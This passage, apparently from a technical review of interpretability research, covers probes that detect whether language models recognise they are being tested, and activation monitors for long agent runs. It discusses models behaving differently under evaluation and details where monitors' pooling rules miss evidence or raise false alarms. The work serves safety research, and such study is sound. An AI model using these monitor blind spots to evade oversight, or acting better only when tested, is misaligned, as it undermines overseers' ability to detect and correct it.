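A trace of that length also puts the grid more than ten windows behind the final tokens, though every full-attention layer can still reach it. The model could therefore still read its real surroundings, but it usually followed the transplanted reasoning instead.

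## At which layers models represent that they are being tested

The grid-world studies looked for what an agent represents about its surroundings. A model can also represent, or state, that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety tests make its behaviour look better than it will be in use.

Researchers could compare a decoded maze with the real one, but they have no such reference for evaluation awareness, because knowing where a prompt came from doesn't tell them whether the model took it for a test. A model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, or a real user's question as a test.

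### How researchers build and score a probe

Most of these studies adapt a recipe from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Their preferred probe comes from 203 short questions, each with two opposite answers. One asks "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" and offers the choices (A) yes and (B) no. One version of the prompt ends with "A" and the other with "B". For each layer *ℓ*, the researchers average the residual stream at the answer letter over all versions whose answer fits a test, do the same for those whose answer fits deployment, and subtract:

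$$v_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell^{\text{test}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{deploy}}}{\lVert \mu_\ell^{\text{test}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{deploy}} \rVert}$$

Each letter is the test answer about half the time, so the probe doesn't simply learn to tell "A" from "B". To score a new prompt *x* with *T* tokens, they take the dot product of every token's state with this direction and average the results:

$$\text{score}_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{\ell,t}(x)\cdot v_\ell$$

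The new prompts come from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a 2024 benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. One part of it contains 200 prompts from tests and 200 from deployment, meaning ordinary use. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt.

In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, this probe did best at layer 23, with an AUROC of 0.816. A random direction at the same layer scored 0.517, and sorting the prompts by length scored 0.584. Nguyen and colleagues picked the best layer on the same SAD prompts they used for the final score, which inflates it somewhat. Several later studies do the same.

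### The best layer in 35 models

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, applied the method to 35 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The median position of the best layer was 46% of the way through the model. The highest AUROC was 0.860, at layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

The best layer varies widely around the median. It is at or past the midpoint in 16 of the 36 rows of Nayan and colleagues' results table, although they write that very few models peak beyond the midpoint. The best layer is layer 1 in Phi-4-mini and the last layer in the table in the base version of Qwen2-7B.

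The best layer also moves when the weights stay the same. Turning on reasoning mode moved it from layer 20 to layer 4 in Qwen3-8B, and from layer 33 to layer 6 in Qwen3-14B. When Nayan and colleagues scored their probes on a different set of prompts, the best layer moved from 16 to 47 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B and from 46 to 2 in the base version. Shifts this large make it unlikely that the model detects tests at one fixed layer. Several layers probably separate the prompts about equally well, so small differences determine which one scores highest.

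### Steering along the probe's direction

To test whether models use this direction, Nayan and colleagues added it to a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B. They then had each model judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The AUROC of these judgements changed by at most 0.017.

In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a direction at layers 4, 9 and 15 together lowered the AUROC from 0.676 to 0.552, while random directions at the same layers changed it by 0.009. Steering towards "evaluation" raised compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards "deployment" lowered it by the same amount. A model that behaves better under test would show the opposite pattern. These results don't establish that steering has to cover several layers, because the single-layer and multi-layer tests used different models, and three additions also steer more strongly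 than one.

Adding a large vector at one layer can make a model express more awareness of being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) added vectors up to as long as the average state in that layer. A language model then rated how clearly each output expressed awareness of a test, from 0 to 3. The average rating rose by about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. They derived the vectors' direction from contrasts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Adding such large vectors may mainly make a model talk about evaluators rather than change how it represents its situation.

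### Model size and training

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) compared 11 models of different sizes. In two families, the layer that best represented being tested was near the top of the smaller models and much lower in the largest ones.

| Model | Best layer, as a share of depth | AUROC at that layer |
|---|---|---|
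| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.96 | 0.791 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.97 | 0.792 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.690 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.02 | 0.754 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.03 | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.89 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.98 | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.30 | 0.586 |

The two Llama 3.2 models in the study peaked in the middle layers. Manek suggests that small models may detect tests from surface cues that take many layers to become readable, while larger ones represent the context of the whole prompt early. Manek is cautious about this because a probe cannot distinguish a feature computed late from one present early in a less readable form.

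The result for Qwen2.5 14B counts against this explanation. Its exact depth of 0.021 works out to the first of 48 layers, and Manek reads each state before that layer's attention, when it contains only the learned code for the token at that position. The direction there comes from the codes for the answer letters. If these are all "A" or "B", the direction can only be the difference between the two letters' codes, which has nothing to do with testing. It still separated the SAD prompts with an AUROC of 0.754.

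The two kinds of SAD prompt must therefore differ enough in vocabulary for a crude word count to distinguish them. In Nayan and colleagues' table, 25 of the 36 best scores are below 0.754. The probes with those scores may well detect more than vocabulary, but an AUROC of about 0.75 on SAD doesn't prove it.

The rest of the trend is also uncertain. Gemma 2 27B scored only 0.586, so the location of its peak means little. For Gemma 2 9B, Manek found the best layer near the top, but Nayan and colleagues, using much the same method, found it at layer 4 in both the base and instruction-tuned versions.

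Whether awareness itself grows with model size is also disputed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, in which larger models had AUROCs further from 0.5. Qwen models did not follow the trend, and the analysis excluded them on the grounds that they might have seen the test data in training. Manek looked for signs that Qwen had memorised the SAD prompts and found none. In Manek's results, the AUROC both rises and falls as models get larger in Qwen2.5, and only falls in Gemma 2.

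Heidari and colleagues tracked the signal through training, using the published checkpoints of Olmo 3. Their probe reads only the last token of a prompt, and they scored it on how well it separated honesty-benchmark prompts from prompts in real users' chats. The probe could already do this in the base models, before any training on instructions. Its AUROC rose after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and then stayed about the same through two further stages. The probe directions from these three later stages were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model.

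The share of outputs with any explicit sign of awareness also rose after fine-tuning, from 0.5% to 3.7% in the 7B model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the 32B model. In the 32B model, it rose again to 6.1% after training for reasoning. But the probe hardly predicted which prompts would lead to such outputs. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model, and in most it was no higher than for random directions.

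The gain from fine-tuning may be specific to Olmo or to this way of measuring. Nayan and colleagues tested 11 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on SAD, and instruction tuning raised the probe's best AUROC in four pairs and lowered it in seven. It did help the models judge transcripts when asked, by up to 0.17 in AUROC. Across models, performance on that task was unrelated to the probe's performance.

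### Whether probes detect tests or the format of tests

Most benchmark questions are self-contained and often offer four lettered choices, while real users write loosely and leave things out. A classifier that only recognises this format would therefore score well at telling tests from real use. But it would miss a test that looks like ordinary work, and it would wrongly flag an exam question that a student pastes in.

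*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) built a set of prompts to separate whether a prompt is a test from whether it is laid out like a benchmark. A language model rewrote real users' requests as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options, while keeping what the user wanted to know. The tests without a benchmark layout were opening lines from a dialogue-reasoning dataset. Devbunova trained an ordinary probe on the last-token states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using only standard benchmark questions and unaltered user requests of similar length. A paired probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt, so layout alone could not reveal whether a prompt was a test.

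| Prompts | Ordinary probe labels as tests | Paired probe labels as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| User requests as written | 0% | 0% |
| Opening lines from the dialogue dataset | 0% | 100% |

The ordinary probe's output tracked the prompts' layout almost perfectly. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was not responding to style. Both probes gave much the same results at every layer reported, from 8 to 31. Neither probe labelled any prompts from two sets of harmful requests as tests, although researchers use those sets to test models.

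This objection applies to some probes more than others. Nguyen and colleagues and Heidari and colleagues used contrasting pairs with the same layout on both sides, so their probes' directions can't simply encode layout differences in the training data. But the prompts used for scoring differ in format and wording. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that their probe sometimes flagged real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems.

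The paired probe is the main reply to the objection, since it suggests that the activations separate testing from format. But all its dialogue lines came from one dataset, and one language model wrote all the rewritten requests. The probe could have learned to recognise these sources without learning anything about tests. The perfect score on the dialogue lines makes this likely, because the first line of an everyday conversation rarely gives a reader reason to suspect a test. Holding out a whole source during training would show whether the probe had learned something more general.

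In a second reply, Nayan and colleagues altered SAD prompts in ways that cut the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's own answers from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while a trained probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The three alterations in that comparison only added a fixed passage before or after every prompt. The probe could still pick up the original wording, so the result is weak evidence about whether it relies on format.

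Their better evidence comes from building probes from contrasting pairs and scoring them on Devbunova's prompts. In ten Gemma models, the best layer reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75. Some signal therefore remains when format is controlled, but choosing the best layer afterwards inflates these figures, and the prompts still come from different sources.

Four lettered answer options are legitimate evidence of a test, and a model may use them to represent that it is being tested, which may then affect its behavior. But a probe can succeed on benchmarks by detecting the format alone, so its success doesn't prove that the model represents that it is being tested.

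### A model trained to mark its suspicion

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to label each prompt by whether the model had concluded it was a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a company whose models add "§" to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed nearly all mentions of evaluation and the sign from the model's written reasoning.

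When the system prompt identified the model as one of the company's, the model wrote the sign in 99.7% of its answers to exam-style questions from the MMLU benchmark, 5.0% of its answers to a set of harmful requests, and 14.8% of its answers in real users' chats. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the rate for harmful requests to 94.3%. Telling it that it was not being evaluated lowered the rate below 1% on every set of prompts. Whether the model writes the sign therefore depends on what it is told about its situation as well as on format.

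Without such a statement, the model relies mostly on format. The sign appeared more often on prompts where the original model had remarked that a question looked like a test item (rank correlation 0.42), but not on prompts where it had remarked that the user might be testing it (−0.09).

Donnelly and colleagues then used activations to try to predict the sign before it appeared. They built ten probes on the original model, so that no probe could learn what the sign meant. The probes worked best at the end of the template text, just before the model starts to reason. As in the grid-world study, a token there can reflect the prompt only through information that other positions have passed to it. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four sets of prompts. The four probes built from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56.

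Two other methods did moderately well at best. The Jacobian Lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, scored 0.717. Activation Oracles, copies of the model trained to answer questions about an activation, scored 0.632. Each figure is for the best of many variants. For comparison, the researchers tested 12 neutral directions, whose 95th-percentile score was 0.692, higher than the best probe's score.

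These scores are much lower than those in the earlier studies, partly because the test is harder. Donnelly and colleagues calculated each AUROC within one set of prompts, where most prompts share a format, so a probe that only separates benchmarks from chats scores low. The extra training may also have made the probes less accurate by changing the model's activations. The study covers only one model with this extra training.

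The probe built from 16 contrasting pairs failed to predict the sign, with a median AUROC of 0.485, slightly below chance. But when the researchers added the probe's direction at six layers, the sign's rate on harmful requests rose from 5.0% to 40.8%.

The best layer for the same probe depended on the token position where it was applied, so a layer number means little without the position. The best layer was 63 at the first token of the user's message, 14 just before the reasoning, 9 at the first token of the reasoning, and 36 a quarter of the way through it.

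### Nearby phrases and scattered clues

A lettered list of answers or a line such as "The following is a benchmark test query" takes up at most a few dozen tokens, so even a layer with a 128-token window can detect it.

Other signs of a test are suspicious only in combination. Suppose an agent reads at the start of a job that a company has 4,000 customers, and 20,000 tokens later it opens the customer database and finds three rows. To represent the mismatch, the model has to have some state that depends on both facts, whether through a direct read, a relay or a written note.

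The depth of a probe's best layer is weak evidence of which of these happened. Qwen3-8B uses full attention in every layer, so layer 4 can draw on distant text as directly as layer 20. A late peak doesn't prove that a model combined distant clues either, because recognising a nearby phrase may also take many layers.

A layer's depth limits how far back it can draw information only in models with sliding windows. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* identifies layer 3 as the best layer in Gemma 3 27B, which is below the model's first full-attention layer. The state at a position there can depend on at most 3,069 earlier tokens, or 4,092 if layers are numbered from zero, so it cannot combine clues 20,000 tokens apart. But there is no reason to combine clues that far apart with the SAD prompts. One of them reads, in full, "Could you write me a lecture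 about Critical Path Method (CPM)?"

Averaging a probe's scores over tokens makes layer depth even less informative about the distance over which the model combines information. If two clues far apart in the prompt each push the state at their own position towards "test", the average rises even though no state contains both. The averaging has then combined the clues, which the model itself may never have done. In the extreme case, Qwen2.5 14B, the best layer came before any attention, where no state can depend on another token, yet the averaged score still separated the prompts.

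Reading a single late position avoids this problem, because any information found there must have reached it. Devbunova, Heidari and colleagues, and Donnelly and colleagues all did this. But the median question in Devbunova's benchmark is 248 characters long, only a few dozen tokens. Donnelly and colleagues came closest to studying combinations of cues, with a benchmark that adds or removes seven cues that the model is being tested, but they don't report results by the distance between cues.

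None of these seven studies varied that distance, so their depth results don't show whether models recognise only nearby phrases or also combine scattered clues.

An experiment could settle this by using two facts that are informative only in combination. Each prompt would say that a company has either 4,000 customers or three, and later show a database with either 4,000 customer records or three. Each number would appear equally often in matching and mismatching prompts, so a probe could not tell the two kinds of prompt apart by vocabulary, format or averaging. The experimenter would increase the gap between the two facts from 100 to 50,000 tokens and probe the last token. In Gemma 3 27B, a probe after the fifth layer should fail once the first fact is more than 5,115 tokens back, but a probe after the sixth could succeed. If blocking later positions from attending to the first fact in the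 full-attention layers removed the signal, the model's recognition of the mismatch would depend on long-range attention.

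## Monitoring long agent runs from internal activations

A probe gives one score for each position it reads, and a long agent run can have hundreds of thousands of positions. A monitor has to combine these scores to decide whether to raise an alarm. The rule for combining them determines whether a few suspicious tokens stand out in a long run, and whether the monitor can detect two facts that matter only together.

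AI companies already use such monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and human responders. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic wants them too, because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models improve. More of the models' thinking may never appear in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

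### Four ways to pool the scores

Let *s<sub>j</sub>* be the probe's score at position *j*, in a run of *T* positions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compare several ways of combining these scores. In their simplest form, the main ones are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} s_j, \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_j\, s_j$$

$$\text{attention-weighted} = \frac{\sum_j e^{r_j}\, s_j}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}, \qquad \text{maximum of rolling means} = \max_t\; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} s_j$$

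In the attention-weighted rule, *r<sub>j</sub>* is a second learned score for how much position *j* should count. In the last rule, the monitor averages every group of *w* neighbouring positions and keeps the highest average. This *w* is a setting of the monitor, unrelated to the model's attention window. Ten neighbouring states in a late layer can contain information from anywhere in the text.

Suppose ten neighbouring tokens in a run score 5 and all others score 0. Suppose also that *r* in the attention-weighted rule equals each token's score. The rolling rule averages ten positions.

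| Rule | Ten scores of 5 in 1,000 tokens | Ten scores of 5 in 100,000 tokens | One score of 5 in 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Attention-weighted | 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The mean is so small in the longer run that no practical threshold would separate that run from a harmless one. The attention-weighted rule works at 1,000 tokens but fails at 100,000. An *r* of 5 gives each suspicious token 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, so the ten suspicious tokens together get 60% of the total weight in the short run but only 1.5% in the long one. Retrieval heads put less weight on the right link in long lists for the same reason. To give the ten tokens half the weight in the long run, *r* would have to be about 9.2, and short training texts don't require a value that high.

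The maximum token score doesn't weaken as a text gets longer, but it produces more false alarms. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of triggering an alarm. That chance rises to about 10% at 100,000 tokens and 59% at 900,000. Rolling means reduce this problem because several neighbouring tokens have to score highly at once.

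### Evidence in two distant places

Early in a job, a user tells an agent that the folder "archive" holds the only copy of the customer files. About 90,000 tokens later, the agent writes a command to delete "archive". The statement is harmless by itself, and agents often delete folders. Suppose the probe gives ten tokens in the statement and ten in the command a score of 1 each, and the monitor raises an alarm at 3.

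If the model processes the command without connecting it to the statement, the highest rolling mean is 1 and the monitor does not trigger an alarm. If an attention head carries information from the statement to the command's tokens, and the model represents that the command would destroy the only copy, those tokens can score 5. This raises the highest rolling mean to 5 and triggers the alarm.

The monitor can't connect the two passages itself, because each score depends on the state at one position and each rolling mean covers only ten neighbouring positions, too few to include both passages. A rolling maximum therefore detects evidence split between them only if the model has already combined it in one state, through a direct read, a relay or a written note.

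The mean adds up scores from distant parts of a run, but a statement and a command give the same mean as two statements, 0.0002 in a run of 100,000 tokens.

A probe with several heads can do a little more. In one of Kramár and colleagues' designs, MultiMax, each head has its own scoring direction, and the probe adds up the heads' separate maxima:

$$f = \sum_{h} \max_{j}\; v_h \cdot y_j$$

*y<sub>j</sub>* is the state at position *j* after a small network has processed it, and *v<sub>h</sub>* is the direction for head *h*. One head could respond to statements about irreplaceable files and another to deletions, so that the total is high only when both occur. But the total would be just as high if the agent deleted a different, worthless folder. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the two folder names, and in this design only the monitored model can do that.

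These conclusions follow from the formulas. No one has yet tested them on long runs with split evidence.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read activations from a single layer in the middle of the model. The researchers trained nearly all of them only on short-context data and also used short prompts to set the alarm thresholds. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, which combined a request with whole code repositories.

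| Classifier | Harmful long prompts missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts | Weighted error over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention-weighted | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention-weighted, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
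| Design found by automated search | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The results match the arithmetic. The mean and the short-trained attention-weighted rule missed most harmful requests in long prompts, and they raised few false alarms there because they rarely flagged anything. MultiMax caught nearly all the harmful requests, but with 20 heads it also flagged 1.12% of harmless short prompts and 82.14% of harmless long ones.

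The rolling design here is slightly more complex than the basic formula. It uses ten heads and takes an attention-weighted average within each group of ten tokens, so the softmax divides its weight among only those ten, however long the prompt is.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the training program had to keep moving data in and out. The design with an error of 2.53% needed no long training prompts. It came from a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code, producing about 2,500 versions.

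The small gap in weighted error, 2.38% against 2.53%, understates how much training on long prompts helps with long runs. The weighted error covers nine kinds of test, most of them on shorter text, and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. On long prompts alone, the probe trained on them missed 1.34% of harmful requests, compared with 4.76% for the probe trained without them, and it also raised fewer false alarms. The probe trained without long prompts made up for this on other tests, for example by raising fewer false alarms on short prompts.

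Each long harmful prompt contained the whole request in one place (the start, the end or just before the last repository). These prompts therefore tested whether a probe can find a local signal in a long text, which a rolling maximum does well. The closest test to split evidence used conversations whose harmful purpose became clear over several turns. The rolling design missed 26% of these and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. But the conversations became openly malicious by the end, so a classifier could succeed without combining distant turns.

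Kramár and colleagues applied the probes only to user input and did not test whether the probes could flag a run partway through. A monitor can update the probes' scores during a run. For a rolling maximum, it stores the last few scores and the highest average so far, and for an attention-weighted average, it stores running totals of the numerator and denominator. However, a maximum never goes down, so a threshold that suits short runs will raise too many alarms on long ones.

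### Evidence spread through a conversation

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), the probes that did best pooled over the whole text. The probes detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The researchers trained them on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations in which a model uses tools. The probes read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers chose that layer by cross-validation, which compares options on held-out training data.

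The best results came from the attention-weighted rule, a similar rule that weights each token by its own score, and the plain mean. The two rules based on a maximum did relatively well only on one medical dataset, perhaps because particular words in it reveal the stakes. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens, and a maximum discards most of that evidence.

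The two studies' findings are therefore compatible. A mean suits evidence spread through a text of ordinary length, while a rolling maximum suits a short passage in a very long one. An agent run can contain both kinds of evidence, such as a gradual drift away from the task and a single harmful command. Using both rules would take little extra computation, though neither study tested the combination on agent runs.

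The best probe had an average AUROC above 0.91 and used about a millionth of the computation of the language-model monitors it matched. But with the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary conversations triggered an alarm, it caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, a larger share than in real traffic. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, the probe would raise about 430 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones per million conversations.

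McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first filter. When they sent the cases with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores, the combination usually did better than the probe or the language model alone. Kramár and colleagues similarly found that sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using only the probe or only Gemini, though the error bars are wide.

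### How much the original activations add

Reading activations from the original run may add little over rerunning the same text through the model in a different format. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in four Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models with 12 to 32 billion parameters.

In the main task, a model reads an anecdote from an online forum and judges whether its author was in the wrong. The prompt includes a hint from the user about the answer. The monitor is given only cases where the model gave the hinted answer, and has to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers could check these predictions because they also ran each prompt without the hint.

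The monitor is a small set of extra weights added to the model. They are active only after the interaction has ended, when the model processes a question about its own behaviour. The monitor can't change the original states, but it can attend to their cached keys and values, so it learns which positions and layers to use.

The researchers trained one monitor on the original states and three others on altered versions of the same interaction:

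- **Paraphrased:** the prompt has different wording but the same meaning.
- **Serialized:** the exact text appears inside a single user message.
- **System prompted:** the exact text and chat format follow an added notice that this is a replay.

All four monitors had to predict what happened in the original run. The monitor with the original states had the highest average AUROC in every model, at 0.96 to 0.98, but it beat the next best by at most 0.014. The paraphrased version did worst, at 0.87 to 0.91, so the exact wording mattered more than the exact computation.

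The gain was often larger on anecdotes where rewording the prompt changed the model's answer without a hint. In these borderline cases, the meaning of the text doesn't determine what the model will do, so details of the original computation can help more with prediction. A simple baseline that uses only how strongly the model preferred the hinted answer did well overall, but its AUROC fell by up to 0.275 on these cases.

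All four monitors used states from the same model, and every version contained the whole interaction, so the small average gain doesn't show that a monitor can work without activations or that part of the text is enough. The model chose between two answers and wrote no reasoning, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the original states would add over a long task. Oldfield and colleagues caution that the simple baseline's success may not extend to complex behaviours that appear only over long tasks.

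A monitor that appends a question to the end of a long run would also have the same attention limits as the model. In Gemma 4, the question's tokens could attend to distant cache entries only in the full-attention layers.

### Translating activations into text

Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly because models may write out less of their thinking. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's tools for reading activations. One copy of a model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model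 represented that it was being tested but did not say so in its output.

The training rewards a description that helps rebuild the activation, but such a description can still be false. A fluent sentence can also sound more certain than a score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods, including changes to the prompt. In a long run, someone still has to choose which of the thousands of activations to translate.

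### Which layers and positions to read

According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer and only the user's input, while Anthropic's misuse probes read all layers and the whole exchange. The two systems are meant to detect different kinds of misuse, so their results don't show which design is better.

Experiments on evaluation awareness support building monitors that read several layers. The best layer to read changed when researchers turned on reasoning mode, used different test prompts or read a different token, so a monitor that depends on one layer could weaken when conditions change. This is an inference, since those studies did not compare single-layer and multi-layer monitors on agent runs.

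In models with sliding-window attention, the early layers can't combine information from distant tokens. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, only the states from layer 6 upwards can combine facts more than 5,115 tokens apart, so a monitor for long runs has to read one of those layers. The best choice among them is untested. Layers shortly after a full-attention layer are reasonable candidates, because the feed-forward parts may need a few layers to compute what follows from the retrieved information.

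The best token position for a monitor to read depends on what it is meant to detect, and this has been tested in small settings. In the grid-world agent, the template tokens before the reasoning contained more information about the map, and those after it contained more about the next move. In McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, reading only the last token of a conversation consistently did poorly. It seems sensible to score every position and also train separate probes for fixed points, such as the tokens just before a command, but no one has tested that combination on long runs.

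### Goals between the steps that use them

An agent told at the start of a job never to delete customer files may spend thousands of tokens on work unrelated to deletion. With full attention, it can look back at the instruction when a deletion comes up, much as a reasoning model can reread a written plan, so the activations at the tokens in between don't have to contain the instruction.

A probe on the current position could then detect the instruction when the agent considers a deletion, fail to detect it for the next 5,000 tokens, and detect it again at the next deletion. A low score in between would not mean that the agent had dropped the instruction. Averaging the scores over the whole stretch would make an agent that follows the instruction look like one that had forgotten it.

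Sampling has a similar weakness. If the instruction is readable only at 20 neighbouring tokens and the monitor reads every hundredth position, it misses all of them four times out of five. Running a probe at every position takes little compute, so there is little reason to sample.

The activations at an instruction's tokens are fixed once the model has computed them, so a monitor that reads only those activations can't tell whether the agent later uses the instruction or ignores it.

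This consequence is inferred. It fits the finding that the active retrieval heads change from one token to the next, but those measurements come from short answers about long texts. A direct test would record the probe's score at every token of a long run, and that token's attention to the instruction. The agent is fetching the goal when needed if the score rises only where attention to the instruction rises, and carrying the goal forward if the score stays high throughout.

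### Monitors that see only recent text

To save money, a monitor might process only the last few thousand tokens of a run. It would miss any information from earlier text that the agent's states still contain. For example, if the user said early on that "clean up" means deleting a folder, the agent's state at a later "clean up" may include that meaning, even though the recent text doesn't include the definition.

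DeLise and Cromelin's rolling-cache experiments showed that this difference affects what a model can do. Models identified a secret code far more often from states computed while the phrase defining it was still in the cache than from states recomputed without the phrase. The experiments used only short phrases and small distances, and they tested the models' answers rather than a monitor, so the effect on a monitor is an inference.

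An activation probe doesn't protect against this if the monitor computes the activations from only the recent text. The monitor has to read the agent's live states or recompute them from the complete text. Oldfield and colleagues found that replaying the exact tokens from the beginning worked almost as well as using the live cache. An operator can therefore save the full transcript and discard the much larger cache, as long as the same model remains available. They tested this on short interactions, and replaying a very long run would take more compute.

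The problem occurs only while the agent continues from the same cache. If the agent starts each step from a new prompt, as the grid-world agent did, a monitor that processes the whole prompt misses nothing from earlier steps.

### Checking that a readable plan has an effect

If a score computed from an agent's activations reliably rises before harmful commands, an operator can pause the agent when the score rises and inspect what it is doing. But the operator can't conclude from the score alone that the agent was following a plan, or that removing the internal state the score tracks would have prevented the command.

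A probe can detect information that has little effect on the model's output, though experiments have shown this only on short texts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the newline, but replacing those activations hardly changed the ending. A probe meant to detect evaluation awareness may instead respond to the format of benchmark questions.

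An investigator could do the causal check on a flagged agent run in an isolated copy of the agent's environment. They would save the run up to the flagged position and let the agent continue from there 20 times. Then they would replace the flagged state with one from a similar run without the suspected plan, and let the agent continue another 20 times. If the harmful command appeared in 16 of the first 20 continuations and four of the second 20, the flagged state probably contributed to it. A third set of continuations, using a state from an unrelated run, would show whether any disturbance at that position has the same effect.

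If the command appeared equally often in all three sets, the plan might still be real. The agent could have reread it in its notes or used a copy in another state, just as Gemma-3-27B kept rhyming when it could not attend to the newline. The investigator would have to block those routes too, by removing the written plan or cutting off attention to several positions at once. The test takes dozens of continuations for each suspected plan, so it is better suited to investigating flagged runs than to continuous monitoring. The procedure is inferred from work on couplets, and its reliability on long agent runs is untested.
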